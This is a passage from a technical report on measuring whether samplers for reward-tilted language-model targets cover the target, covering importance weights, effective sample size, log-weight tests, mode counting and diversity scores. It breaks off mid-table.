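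Their 2021 text experiments used GPT-2 small. One target was the model restricted to texts containing the word "Wikileaks". As proposals they tried GPT-2 itself, GPT-2 with a prompt such as "Here is what I know about Wikileaks:", and a policy trained with distributional policy gradient. With GPT-2 itself as the proposal, every weight is 0 or 1, so a threshold of 1 gives ordinary rejection sampling. The other proposals produce the word more often but also change the rest of the text, which needs correcting. Other targets were biographies of scientists, half of them women, and paraphrases of a given sentence. They estimated that QRS could get as close to these targets as they liked if they accepted a smaller share of samples. At similar efficiency, Markov chain methods based on local edits did much worse on constraint satisfaction, fluency and diversity.

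These estimates can miss regions that the proposal rarely samples. If $c$ is at least as large as the largest weight in the sample, then $\hat Z_c=\hat Z$, and the estimated distance is exactly zero whatever the true distance is. Suppose the proposal is the faulty sampler from the two-mode example and $c=Z$. In a typical sample of 1,000 draws, every weight is $0.5Z$, so the estimated distance is zero and the acceptance rate is 50%. Only about two in a million accepted texts are wrong-size complaints, and the true distance is still about 0.5. The theorem's bound, also 0.5, is correct, but the estimate of $\sigma(A_c)$ is wrong because it comes out as 1.

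A threshold of $500{,}000Z$ would make the sampler exact, at an acceptance rate of one in 500,000, but one could not tell from a typical sample that the threshold needs to be that high. If the proposal gives some target texts a probability of exactly zero, no threshold makes the sampler exact. Eikema and colleagues note that, as the threshold rises, the true bound then levels off at the target probability of those texts. The estimated bound still falls to zero, because no draw from the proposal can include them.

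### ESS during language-model training

In 2026, several groups measured ESS while training language models, mostly to keep training stable. In many training systems, one copy of the model generates responses while another is trained on them, so the responses come from a slightly outdated version of the model. The trainer corrects for this by weighting each response by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The numerator uses the current policy, not the reward-tilted target.

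Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems using responses sampled up to ten updates earlier. In the run they present as typical, the ESS fraction of whole-response weights collapsed first. The KL divergence between the two policies then rose sharply, and reward and test accuracy fell sharply. To prevent this, they multiply the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the current ESS fraction to its value in training without delay. If the fraction drops to a quarter of that value, the learning rate halves.

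Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, computed the ESS from per-token weights. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on an arithmetic game for 40 steps while the copy that generated the responses kept its initial parameters. If the log weights were normally distributed with mean $\mu$, the ESS fraction would be $e^{2\mu}$ and would fall below one half at $\mu=-0.35$, which was reached at step 14. The measured fraction fell below one half at step 11, when $\mu$ was only $-0.15$, because a small share of tokens had very large weights. At the same step, the model began to drift from models trained with an up-to-date copy. By step 30, its KL divergence from them was 152 times the divergence between two such models.

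ESS fractions from the two studies aren't comparable. If the tokens in a response were independent and each had an ESS fraction of 0.99, a 500-token response would have a fraction of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%.

In both studies, a fall in ESS was a useful warning that the trainer's estimates had become unreliable. Neither study measured coverage of a reward-tilted target. If the old and new policies both give wrong-size complaints a probability of one in a million, all the weights can be close to 1 and the ESS close to 100%. Even when comparing only two policies, measurements on the sampler's own outputs can miss a failure. Li and colleagues report collapses that did not show up in a KL divergence computed on texts written by the outdated copy.

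## Scoring outputs the sampler did not produce

A sampler's own outputs don't show that it almost never returns wrong-size complaints. But if the sampler is a fine-tuned policy, we can compute $q(y)$ for a wrong-size complaint that someone else wrote, and that probability can reveal the omission.

### The constant-log-weight test

A correct sampler gives every text the same importance weight, $Z$, so the logarithm of the weight is also the same for every text:

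$$\ell(y)=\log p_0(y)+\frac{r(y)}{\beta}-\log q(y)=\log Z.$$

For any sampler, the difference $\ell(y_1)-\ell(y_2)$ is the sampler's error in the log-ratio of the two texts' probabilities, and the tester can compute it without knowing $Z$.

In the two-mode example, $\ell$ is $\log Z-0.69$ for every complaint about a broken product and $\log Z+13.1$ for every complaint about the wrong size. These values differ by 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, and one wrong-size complaint is enough to reveal the difference.

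*Improved sampling via learned diffusions* (2023) gives a formal version, the *log-variance divergence*, which is the variance of the log-ratio of two distributions, taken under a third distribution that the tester may choose. Adding a constant doesn't change a variance, so $\log Z$ drops out. In the two-mode example, the variance of $\ell$ is about 48 when half the test texts are wrong-size complaints, but only 0.0002 when the test texts come from the faulty sampler.

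*Foundation Posteriors for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (2022) computes this variance from the sampler's own draws. Such draws rarely reveal a missing mode, because the chance that a draw's $\ell$ exceeds $\log Z$ by $t$ nats or more is at most $e^{-t}$ (*Estimators of Entropy and Information via Inference in Probabilistic Models*, 2022). For 13.1 nats, this bound is about two in a million.

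Logarithms also keep the variance manageable on long texts. *Sequential Controlled Langevin Diffusions* (2024) notes that the log-variance divergence does not grow exponentially with dimension. If each of 500 tokens adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, the variance of $\ell$ is 20, while the relative variance of the weights is about 500 million.

The squared difference between $\ell$ and an estimate of $\log Z$ is also the GFlowNet training loss from the first section, so the test amounts to computing that loss on texts the sampler did not produce. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates the expected value of such losses to the error in the final distribution.

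### Choosing the texts and reading the result

Besides high-reward samples from the base model, a tester can score human-written texts and the outputs of other samplers. Each source has its own gaps. The base model may almost never produce the highest-reward texts, and samplers trained the same way may all miss the same mode.

Near copies of the training texts make the test too easy. In a study of small graphs, *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (Atanackovic and Bengio, 2024) avoided this by holding out selected graphs with at least six nodes, along with every graph that the generator could build from them. For text, a tester could hold out a whole topic or solution method.

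The tester computes $\ell$ for each text using the sampler's prompt, tokenisation and sampling settings, then compares the values with those of the sampler's own outputs. The sampler gives a text too little probability relative to those outputs if the text's $\ell$ is far above theirs, and too much if it is far below. If a cut-off on unlikely tokens gives a text zero probability, $\ell$ is infinite.

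Whether a gap is significant depends on how much $\ell$ normally varies. If each token of a 200-token text adds an independent error of 0.1 nats, $\ell$ has a standard deviation of 1.4, and a gap of 13.8 is clearly not chance. If the errors are 0.5 nats per token, the standard deviation is 7, and a gap of 13.8 in a single text could be chance.

For GFlowNets, Holeczek and colleagues advise choosing reference objects from the full range of rewards and looking for outliers. Low-reward texts help detect over-dispersion. For the sampler that returns word salad half the time, though, the best evidence is in its own outputs, where $\ell$ is 13.8 nats lower for the word salad than for the real reviews.

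We can't tell from a large gap how much of the target the sampler misses. Suppose wrong-size complaints made up only a thousandth of the target and the sampler returned them one time in a billion. The gap would again be 13.8 nats, but the forward KL would be 0.013 instead of 6.2.

Any average also depends on which texts are included. Atanackovic and Bengio trained GFlowNets on a space of 72,296 graphs, small enough to compute every probability exactly. Their measures included the mean absolute error in log-probability, which counts every graph equally, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which depends more on the graphs that the target or the sampler makes likely. The choice of measure partly determined which tasks looked hardest.

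### Samplers that cannot score a text

The test needs $q(y)$, which is intractable for sequential Monte Carlo. *Best-of-n* sampling, which draws $n$ texts from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward, doesn't supply $q(y)$ either, but we can approximate it. If rewards don't tie and each text is individually rare,

$$q(y)\approx n\,p_0(y)\,F(r(y))^{n-1},$$

where $F(r)$ is the fraction of base-model texts with a reward of at most $r$. A tester can estimate $F$ from base-model samples, although the estimate is poor for rewards near the bottom of the range. The base model's probability then cancels in $\ell$, which leaves a function of the reward alone.

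For $n=16$, best-of-n increases the base model's log-probability gap between a top-reward text and a median-reward text by $15\ln 2\approx10.4$ nats. The target increases it by the reward difference divided by $\beta$. If the rewards are 1.0 and 0.5, the two increases are equal at $\beta\approx0.048$, but they may still differ for texts with other rewards.

### Rank correlation

*Order-Preserving GFlowNets* (2023) notes that the correlation GFlowNet developers report is often Spearman's. This correlation compares only the ranks of sampling probability and reward, so it equals 1 whenever both put the objects in the same order.

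Suppose $q$ is proportional to $\sigma^2$ in the sixteen-string example. Squaring preserves the order, so the rank correlation between $q$ and $\sigma$ is 1. But the sampler returns 1111 in 84% of samples instead of 43%, and its total variation distance from the target is 0.40. The constant-log-weight test detects the error, because $\ell$ differs by 4.2 nats between 1111 and 0101. A plot of $\log q$ against $\log p_0+r/\beta$ would also show the error, because its slope would be 2 instead of 1.

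Correlating with the reward makes sense for a standard GFlowNet, whose target is proportional to the reward. A reward-tilted target also depends on the base model, so the correlation should be with $\log p_0(y)+r(y)/\beta$. In the sixteen-string example, a perfect sampler has a rank correlation of only 0.79 with the reward. A sampler that ignored the base model and returned strings in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$ would have a rank correlation of 1, even though its total variation distance from the target is 0.22. Reward alone is adequate only if the base model assigns the compared texts about the same probability. If all the texts have the same reward, as correct answers often do, the correlation with reward is undefined, even though their order under the target still depends on their base-model probabilities.

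*Controlling Exploration-Exploitation in GFlowNets via Markov Chain Perspectives* (Chen, Drapeau and colleagues, 2026) reports both rank correlations on held-out objects and counts of high-reward objects found during training. On a task with 60 chosen 120-bit strings to find, samplers trained with three standard objectives had correlations of 0.57 or 0.58, but they found about 10, 38 and 59 of the strings. Because these counts cover all of training, they don't prove that the final samplers differed as much.

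The correlation does respond to some errors. Chen and colleagues' method begins with a deliberately unbalanced objective, which is not guaranteed to lead to the right target, and later switches to the ordinary one. In a molecule task, the correlation rose from about 0.4 to about 0.5 after the switch.

### Flow consistency in subgraphs

da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, propose a measure that compares proportions instead of ranks. *Flow consistency in subgraphs* (FCS) takes a random group $S$ of $b$ objects, rescales both distributions to add up to one within the group, and computes the total variation distance between them:

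$$q_S(y)=\frac{q(y)}{\sum_{y'\in S}q(y')},\qquad \sigma_S(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\phi(y)}{\sum_{y'\in S}p_0(y')\phi(y')},\qquad \mathrm{FCS}=\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{TV}(q_S,\sigma_S)\big].$$

$Z$ cancels within each group. The formula uses this report's notation; the target used by da Silva and colleagues is simply proportional to a reward. For a policy that generates text token by token, $q(y)$ can be computed exactly. A graph can usually be built in many orders, so where necessary they estimate its probability by sampling ways to take it apart.

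If every group of size $b\ge2$ has a positive chance of selection, FCS is provably zero exactly when $q=\sigma$. With groups of two, for example, a zero FCS means that every pair of objects has the right probability ratio, so the whole distribution is right.

The guarantee for a finite test is much weaker. With $m$ random groups and probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{TV}(q,\sigma)\le\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\mathrm{TV}(q_{S_i},\sigma_{S_i})+\frac{|\mathcal X|}{2b}\max_{|S|=b}|q(S)-\sigma(S)|+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

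where $|\mathcal X|$ is the number of possible objects. The proof draws groups with probability proportional to their total probability under the sampler. With 32 groups, the number used in the experiments, and $\delta=0.05$, the last term alone is 0.43. The middle term requires the largest error over all possible groups, which a tester with a large space cannot compute.

On small problems, FCS closely tracked the true total variation distance and was up to a thousand times faster to compute. The rank correlation between the two was 0.99 when the task was generating sets and 0.90 when it was generating sequences. Da Silva and colleagues did not test FCS on language.

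They also used FCS to detect a fault that improved scores on other measures. Two GFlowNet variants should set the value of each finished object equal to its reward. Without this constraint, they sample in proportion to the reward times an arbitrary learned function. The main author of one variant confirmed by email that the code for one of its experiments had omitted the constraint. The unconstrained samplers found more high-reward objects than an ordinary GFlowNet, but their FCS scores correctly showed that they were further from the target.

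A popular "accuracy" score, the sampler's mean reward divided by the target's and capped at 100%, also ranked the faulty samplers above the ordinary GFlowNet. They scored 100% on every task, while the GFlowNet scored 94%, 81% and 97%. Because of the cap, any sampler whose mean reward is too high scores 100%. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) found that a related measure, the error in mean reward, correlated strongly with a standard test of fit (median $R^2$ of 0.87). But a correlation among one set of trained models doesn't guarantee that the measure will detect a different kind of error.

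Niu, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training*, applied FCS to spaces of about $4\times10^{18}$ and $2\times10^{35}$ graphs, using 32 groups of 128. They call FCS an unbiased estimate of total variation distance, but the theorems do not support this because they only bound the difference between FCS and that distance. In the smaller space, an error of $10^{-16}$ in the total probability of a single group is enough to push the middle term above 1.

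In the two-mode example, FCS can differ greatly from the true distance. Suppose all the test texts have equal target probability and are scored in groups of 128. If half of the collection consists of wrong-size complaints, FCS is about 0.5, which matches the true distance. If only one text in a hundred is a wrong-size complaint, FCS is about 0.01. Groups drawn from the faulty sampler would almost always give an FCS of zero.

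Long texts create another difficulty because their probabilities often differ by many nats, so the most probable text can dominate its group. If one text's target score is 20 nats below another's, it holds about two billionths of the pair's probability. If the sampler underweights the less probable text by 13.8 nats, the distance within the pair hardly changes, but the constant-log-weight test would register the full 13.8 nats.

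### Pooling several samplers

To find out how much target probability a missed mode holds, we can combine several samplers into one *mixture proposal*. Each draw picks sampler $k$ with probability $\alpha_k$ and takes a text from it. The mixture gives a text the probability

$$q_{\mathrm{mix}}(y)=\sum_k\alpha_k q_k(y).$$

The mixture's probability of $y$ is at least $\alpha_kq_k(y)$ for every $k$, so the weight of a text under the mixture is at most $1/\alpha_k$ times its weight under sampler $k$ alone. One sampler that covers a mode well is therefore enough to limit the weights there.

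Suppose we take half our samples from the faulty two-mode sampler and half from a second sampler, which writes wrong-size complaints 10% of the time and off-topic text the rest of the time. Within each kind of complaint, both samplers produce the different texts in the right proportions. The figures are rounded.

| Kind of text | Target | Faulty sampler | Second sampler | Mixture | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
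| Broken product | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | $Z$ |
| Wrong size | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | $10Z$ |
| Off-topic | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |

A thousand draws contain about 500 complaints about a broken product and 50 about the wrong size. After weighting, each kind has half the total weight, as in the target. The population ESS fraction is 0.18, compared with four in a million for the faulty sampler alone. The weighted average of the faulty sampler's $\ell$, minus the estimate of $\log Z$, recovers its forward KL of 6.2 nats.

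The denominator has to be each text's probability under the mixture, so every sampler in the mixture must be able to compute the probability of every text, including texts that other samplers produced. If we divided by the probability under only the sampler that produced each text, the typical estimate of $Z$ would be half the true value. Sequential Monte Carlo can supply test texts for the earlier checks, but it can't be part of the mixture because it can't compute the probability of a given text.

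Including the base model in the mixture with share $\alpha$ provides a minimum level of coverage. If the potential never exceeds $M$, no weight exceeds $M/\alpha$, and the population ESS fraction is at least $\alpha Z/M$, which is $\alpha$ times the acceptance rate of rejection sampling. On Zhao and colleagues' toxic-story task, where rejection sampling accepts very few texts, this lower bound would be tiny. If the other samplers miss a mode there, a batch of a few thousand draws could still contain no text from it.

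## Defining and counting distinct high-reward modes

Many researchers judge a sampler by how many distinct high-reward modes it finds. Counting modes requires neither $q(y)$ nor $Z$, so it works even for sequential Monte Carlo and other samplers that cannot compute the probability of a text. But the count depends on the reward threshold, the rule for deciding when two outputs belong to the same mode, the number of outputs examined, and whether those outputs come from the finished sampler or from all of training.

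### Definitions in use

Chen and colleagues define a mode differently in each of their three tasks. In the first, the sampler builds a set of fixed size, and every different set above a reward threshold is a mode. In the second, the modes are 60 preset strings of 120 bits. The sampler finds a mode by returning a string near it in Hamming distance (the number of bits that differ), and further strings near the same mode don't raise the count. In the third, a molecule counts as a new mode if it has a high reward and differs enough from the modes already found. The paper measures difference by Tanimoto similarity, the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number that at least one of them has. This lies between 0 and 1, so the paper's printed threshold of 7 presumably means 0.7.

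Niu and colleagues count every distinct object whose reward is in the top 0.5% as a mode, or the top 0.01% for one molecule task. That task has about 34 million possible molecules, so it has roughly 3,400 modes. Near-identical molecules count as separate modes. The rewards are raw scores raised to a power between 3 and 6. Changing the power changes the target distribution a great deal, but it doesn't change which objects count as modes.

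A definition based on reward alone can even favour samplers that don't match the target. Suppose the target for the bit strings is proportional to $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest planted string. Strings at a moderate distance have lower reward than those close by, but there are so many more of them that a perfect sampler would return strings about 32 bits from a planted one. Only about three in ten million of its samples would be within 10 bits. If a mode counted as found when a sample fell within 10 bits of it, a sampler that found all 60 modes in a few thousand draws would be much too concentrated near the planted strings to match this target.

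### One set of texts, several counts

Tanimoto similarity can compare the words of two texts. The table applies it to five short reviews at two thresholds. The tester goes down the list and counts a review as a new mode if its similarity to every mode already counted is below the threshold.

| Review | New mode at 0.7? | New mode at 0.4? |
|---|---|---|
| A: The handle broke after one day | yes | yes |
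| B: The handle broke after one week | no (0.71 with A) | no |
| C: The zip broke after one week | yes (0.50 with A) | no |
| D: The shirt is one size too small | yes | yes |
| E: The shirt is two sizes too small | yes (0.56 with D) | no |
| Modes | 4 | 2 |

The count also depends on the order in which the tester considers the reviews. If the tester starts with B at a threshold of 0.7, both A and C are too similar to it to count, and the total is three instead of four. Grouping all reviews connected by a chain of similar pairs removes this dependence and also gives three modes here, but long chains can join texts that have little in common.

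Other definitions for text avoid word overlap:

- *Distinct final answers* suit maths problems and short factual questions. The rule is easy to automate, but a problem with one correct answer then has only one correct mode, however many ways there are to prove it.
- *Meaning-equivalence clusters* group two texts if each implies the other. Applied strictly to the five reviews, this gives five modes, because breaking after a day and breaking after a week are different claims.
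- *Labelled strategies* group texts by approach, such as proof by induction or proof by contradiction. The number of modes can't exceed the number of labels, so the person who writes the list largely determines the count.

The two-mode example gets its count by grouping reviews by the kind of complaint. None of these counts is wrong, but a tester should choose the counting rule before looking at any outputs and apply it to every sampler. Reporting the count at several thresholds also helps, since a ranking of samplers that reverses between 0.4 and 0.7 is weak evidence.

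### How many modes a perfect sampler would find

A perfect sampler also misses modes. If a mode has target probability $p$, the chance that $N$ independent draws all miss it is

$$(1-p)^N\approx e^{-Np}.$$

A perfect sampler has probability $(1-p)^N$ of missing a mode with target probability $p$ in $N$ independent draws. For $p=1/10{,}000$ and $N=1{,}000$, this is 0.905, so the sampler misses the mode in about 90% of such runs. It takes about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it. For a mode with a target probability of 10%, the chance of missing it in 1,000 draws is about $10^{-46}$, so if the tester knows the mode exists, its absence is conclusive evidence that the sampler does not match the target.

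When a mode doesn't appear in $N$ draws, we can say with 95% confidence that the sampler's probability for it is below about $3/N$. For 1,000 draws, that is 0.3%.

Adding up over the modes gives the number that a perfect sampler finds on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{modes found}]=\sum_i\big[1-(1-\sigma_i)^N\big],$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the target probability of mode $i$. With 100 equally likely modes, 100 draws find about 63 of them and 1,000 draws nearly always find all 100. A sampler that finds 60 modes in 100 draws is therefore doing about as well as it should, while one that finds only 60 in 1,000 draws is not.

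HypoSpace, the reasoning benchmark from the section on the target's own diversity, makes this comparison possible because the tester knows every valid answer. On causal inference, Sinha and colleagues recovered 44% of the valid answers with inverse probability scaling. A perfect sampler would also recover 44% on average with 58 draws from 100 equally likely answers, so without the number of draws, it is hard to tell whether that percentage reflects poor coverage.

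Equally rewarded answers can't be assumed to have equal probabilities, because a reward-tilted target keeps any imbalance between them in the base model. When the target is uneven, even a perfect sampler recovers fewer distinct answers from the same number of draws. Conversely, a model that sees its earlier answers and avoids repeating them can recover every answer without sampling from the target.

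### Estimating the modes nobody has seen

Statisticians have long tried to estimate what a sample has missed, for example how many species a survey of insects has overlooked. The *Good–Turing* estimator, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of modes seen exactly once, $f_1$. It estimates the total probability of all unseen modes as

$$\hat u=\frac{f_1}{N}.$$

To see why, let $q_i$ be the sampler's probability for mode $i$. The chance of seeing this mode exactly once in $N$ samples is $Nq_i(1-q_i)^{N-1}$, so the expected value of $f_1/N$ is $\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{N-1}$. The expected total probability of the unseen modes is $\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^N$, which is almost the same.

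The statistician Anne Chao's estimator gives an approximate lower bound on the number of unseen modes. It also uses $f_2$, the number of modes seen exactly twice:

$$\hat f_0=\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

Suppose 1,000 outputs fall into 40 modes, of which ten appear once and five appear twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen modes' total probability is 1%, and Chao's estimator suggests there are at least ten unseen modes.

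Both estimates describe the sampler's distribution, so they can miss a target mode that the sampler almost never produces. In the two-mode example, a typical batch contains 1,000 broken-product complaints, so no mode appears exactly once or twice. Good–Turing then estimates the unseen probability as zero, which is almost right for the sampler, where the true value is one in a million, but far from the target's one half. Chao's formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the version usually used in this case estimates zero unseen modes. Even in the rare batch that contains one wrong-size complaint, Good–Turing estimates the unseen probability at only 0.1%.

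Good–Turing is more useful when combined with a few exact target samples. The tester finds the share of these samples whose modes are absent from the sampler's batch. For a perfect sampler, this share should be about $f_1/N$. That is 1% in the example with 40 modes, so if 12 out of 100 exact samples belonged to absent modes, the sampler would clearly be missing part of the target. In the two-mode example, the share would be about 50% instead of the expected 0%.

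### Entropic mode coverage

Blessing and colleagues propose *entropic mode coverage* (EMC) for targets with $M$ known, equally likely modes. It takes into account how evenly the outputs are spread over the modes, which a count does not. Let $p(\xi_i\mid y)$ be the probability that output $y$ belongs to mode $\xi_i$. The paper's formula is

$$\mathrm{EMC}=\mathbb{E}_q\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^M p(\xi_i\mid y)\log_M p(\xi_i\mid y)\Big].$$

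According to the paper, a score of 0 means the sampler always returns the same mode, and a score of 1 means it returns all modes equally often.

The formula printed by Blessing and colleagues gives every sampler a score of zero, even a perfect one. It averages the entropy of each sample's mode probabilities, but they assign each sample to its single most likely mode, so one probability is 1, the others are 0, and the entropy is always zero. Yet they report scores close to 1 for all but one method on two-dimensional mixtures, so they must have computed something else. Using a classifier's unrounded probabilities would not fix the formula, because the score would then be high only if the classifier couldn't tell which mode each sample belonged to.

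The description fits a formula that averages the assignments first and then takes the entropy:

$$\bar p_i=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N p(\xi_i\mid y_n),\qquad \mathrm{EMC}=-\sum_{i=1}^M\bar p_i\log_M\bar p_i.$$

The appendix's version for modes that are not equally likely has the same problem. It replaces the entropy with a Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true mode probabilities, again computed for each sample and then averaged. With two equally likely modes and hard assignments, every sample contributes 0.31, so a perfect sampler and a fully collapsed one get the same score. If we average the assignments before computing the divergence, the perfect sampler scores 0 and the collapsed one still scores 0.31.

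The corrected EMC detects the collapse in the two-mode example, where its exact value is about 0.00002 and a typical batch gives 0. It is much less sensitive when there are many modes. A sampler that never samples one of 40 equally likely modes but is otherwise correct scores 0.993. On a target made from images of the ten digits, the best score in Blessing and colleagues' comparison was 0.951. A sampler that returned nine of the digits equally often and never returned the tenth would score slightly higher, at 0.954.

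EMC is also a poor measure of sample quality, because it assigns every output to its most likely mode, however poor the output is. On the digits, sequential Monte Carlo had the third-highest EMC of the twelve methods (0.873) but the second-worst maximum mean discrepancy from the target. An untrained sampler that scatters its outputs widely can also have a high EMC. To avoid this, Blessing and colleagues report each method's EMC at the point in training where its ELBO is highest.

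### More modes and a worse fit

Niu and colleagues tested whether samplers that find more modes also match the target better. They added a local search that directs training towards high-reward objects to two methods for training GFlowNets. Their four sequence-design tasks, two with DNA sequences and two with molecules, were small enough to compute the sampler's exact distance from the target. With the search, both methods found more distinct high-reward objects during training, but the fit got worse on every dataset except PHO4, one of the two DNA datasets. The search also worsened the fit for both methods on a separate task with about 29,000 possible graphs.

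Niu and colleagues conclude that the search helps discover modes but may hinder accurate modelling of the distribution. Their count covers everything found during training, so it can include objects that the finished sampler rarely returns. For example, if a sampler produces samples from one mode early in training and later produces them only from another, the count includes both modes.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern using a weaker measure of fit, the rank correlation between sampling probability and reward on held-out objects. They compared five standard GFlowNet objectives with versions that begin training with a deliberately unbalanced objective. On medium and large sets, the number of modes rose in all ten comparisons, while the correlation fell in nine and stayed the same in one. The table shows four of these comparisons. Forward-looking objectives also use the rewards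 of unfinished sets.

| Task and objective | Modes, standard | Modes, modified | Correlation, standard | Correlation, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium sets, sub-trajectory balance, forward-looking | 16 | 259 | 0.972 | 0.775 |
| Large sets, detailed balance | 0 | 356 | 0.984 | 0.945 |
| Large sets, detailed balance, forward-looking | 248 | 2,239 | 0.902 | 0.847 |
| Large sets, trajectory balance | 0 | 592 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

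Most of the drops are small, and a high rank correlation doesn't prove a good fit. The standard detailed-balance sampler found no modes even though its correlation was 0.984. This may not be an error, because the sets above the threshold may have so little total probability under the target that a perfect sampler would rarely return one.

The gains on the bit strings are less clear. Chen and colleagues write that their versions found more modes in 21 of 25 settings, but the averages in their table show 19 gains, three ties and three losses. Many of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs. On the molecules, the number of modes found rose for all five objectives. Chen and colleagues leave out the correlations for the two forward-looking objectives because these have a biased target, so their higher mode counts can't be used to judge fit.

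A sampler can find high-reward modes quickly and still match its target poorly, because a mode count ignores how often the sampler returns each object. Suppose a target gives each of 1,000 objects a probability proportional to its reward, where five objects have reward 10 and the rest have reward 0.5. The top five hold 9% of the target's probability, and a perfect sampler needs about 125 draws on average to find them all. A sampler that returns only those five needs about 11 draws, although its total variation distance from the target is 0.91.

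Spreading probability too evenly can also inflate a count. Suppose one mode holds 90% of the target and 100 others hold 0.1% each. In 100 draws, a perfect sampler finds about 10.5 modes on average. A sampler that gives all 101 modes equal probability finds about 64, and its distance from the target is 0.89. If a perfect sampler's expected count is known, a count far above it is evidence of a mismatch.

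When the modes and their proportions are known, comparing the distributions directly is better. Sinha and colleagues did this on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded modes. GRPO and FlowRL put most of their probability on one mode, while inverse probability scaling covered all four. The reported $\ell_1$ distance from the target fell from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, it fell only from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

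These numbers are small because of how the distance was scaled. A sampler with more than half its probability on one of four equally likely modes has a summed $\ell_1$ distance of at least 0.5, so 0.028 must be an average over the grid points. Niu and colleagues warn that this average can't exceed two divided by the number of points, so a badly collapsed sampler can look accurate on a large grid. They report total variation instead.

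### Mode-conditioned training

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a language model to return different answers on request. In its method, MoDA (mode-conditioned diversity alignment), a "mode" is a numbered role in the system prompt, such as "You are role 3", and not a region of the target. The model answers each training prompt under six roles, and each answer $y_i$ earns

$$\lambda_q\,r_{\mathrm{qual}}(y_i)+\lambda_d\,g(y_i)\,\min_{j\ne i}d(y_i,y_j)+\text{penalties}.$$

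Here $r_{\mathrm{qual}}$ rewards quality, $d$ is the distance between two answers' embeddings (numerical representations of their meaning), and the two $\lambda$s are fixed weights. The gate $g$ is 1 if the answer's reward-model score reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. For each prompt, the threshold is the lowest score among five answers from the original model, plus a fixed fraction of the gap between their highest and average scores.

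When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model trained with MoDA gave 40 distinct answers, compared with about 18 from the original Qwen3-8B. When asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in all six samples shown, while MoDA's six roles named six different books. One was *The Night Fire*, a recent crime novel that arguably does not belong on such a list, but a count of distinct answers gives it the same weight as *The Great Gatsby*.

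MoDA can broaden a model's answers without making it a better sampler for a reward-tilted target. Its reward pushes the answers to a prompt apart without preserving their relative probabilities under the target. If each of the six roles always gave its own distinct answer and a user chose among the roles at random, every answer would have a probability of one sixth, even if the target gave one of them 95%. Finding 40 shades in 100 answers could be too few or too many, depending on how the target distributes probability over shades.

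The experiments also show that rewarding diversity can reduce quality. A version of MoDA trained only for diversity had the most diverse answers of all the variants, but the lowest accuracy on general benchmarks in ordinary use, and its accuracy collapsed when it used the roles. Models trained without the penalty for switching languages sometimes mixed languages and lost quality. An automatic rule may count the same answer in English and in French as two modes, even though a reader would count only one.

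With the gate and the penalties, average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2% in ordinary use without roles. But in the version that reasons before answering, the average quality score on NoveltyBench, which the paper uses to test creative writing, fell from 4.90 to 3.39 despite the gate.

### When the reward is wrong

A flawed reward can create modes that nobody wants. Suppose the one-star classifier gives a high score to any negative word repeated several times. "Terrible terrible terrible" and "awful awful awful" then both pass the reward threshold, and they count as distinct under a word-overlap test because they share no words. A sampler that produces such strings from 50 negative words gains 50 modes, even if the base model makes the strings so unlikely that their total probability under the target is one in a million.

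Filtering by the target score, $\log p_0(y)+r(y)/\beta$, instead of the reward alone would exclude these strings when the base model's low probability for them outweighs their high reward, which may not happen with a strong tilt. If the base model makes a nonsense string a million times less likely than a real review, but its reward is 1.0 higher, then at $\beta=0.05$ the string is about 490 times as likely as the review under the target. It can then be part of a mode of the target, and a correct sampler will return it. A person or a separate model must judge the texts to detect this kind of error, since neither the mode count nor a perfect match to the target would reveal it.

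## Why n-gram and embedding diversity scores do not show coverage

Counting modes requires a rule for deciding when two texts belong to the same mode. Diversity scores need no such rule because they average over words or over pairs of texts. Anyone can compute them from a batch of outputs without access to $q(y)$, $Z$ or the reward, and papers often cite them as evidence that a sampler has avoided mode collapse.

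### Four scores on eight short reviews

*Distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words) in a batch, divided by the total number of n-grams.

*Self-BLEU* is based on BLEU, a machine translation score. BLEU measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts, combines the results for several values of $n$, and penalises texts that are too short. Self-BLEU scores each text with the rest of the batch as references and averages the results, so a high value means the batch is repetitive.

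*Mean embedding distance* uses a neural network to turn each text into a vector, called its embedding. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of texts.

The *Vendi score* also starts from pairwise similarities. Let $K$ be the $N\times N$ matrix of similarities between $N$ texts, with ones on the diagonal, and let $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_N$ be the eigenvalues of $K/N$, which add up to one. Then

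$$\mathrm{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big).$$

It equals 1 if all $N$ texts are identical and $N$ if no two have anything in common, so it works as an effective number of different texts.

Batch A has four reviews that make the same complaint in different words: "The mug arrived broken", "It was cracked already", "My cup came smashed" and "Mine turned up shattered". Batch B has four reviews that each make a different complaint: "The mug arrived broken", "The mug arrived late", "The mug arrived dirty" and "The mug arrived unwrapped".

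| Score | A: one complaint | B: four complaints |
|---|---|---|
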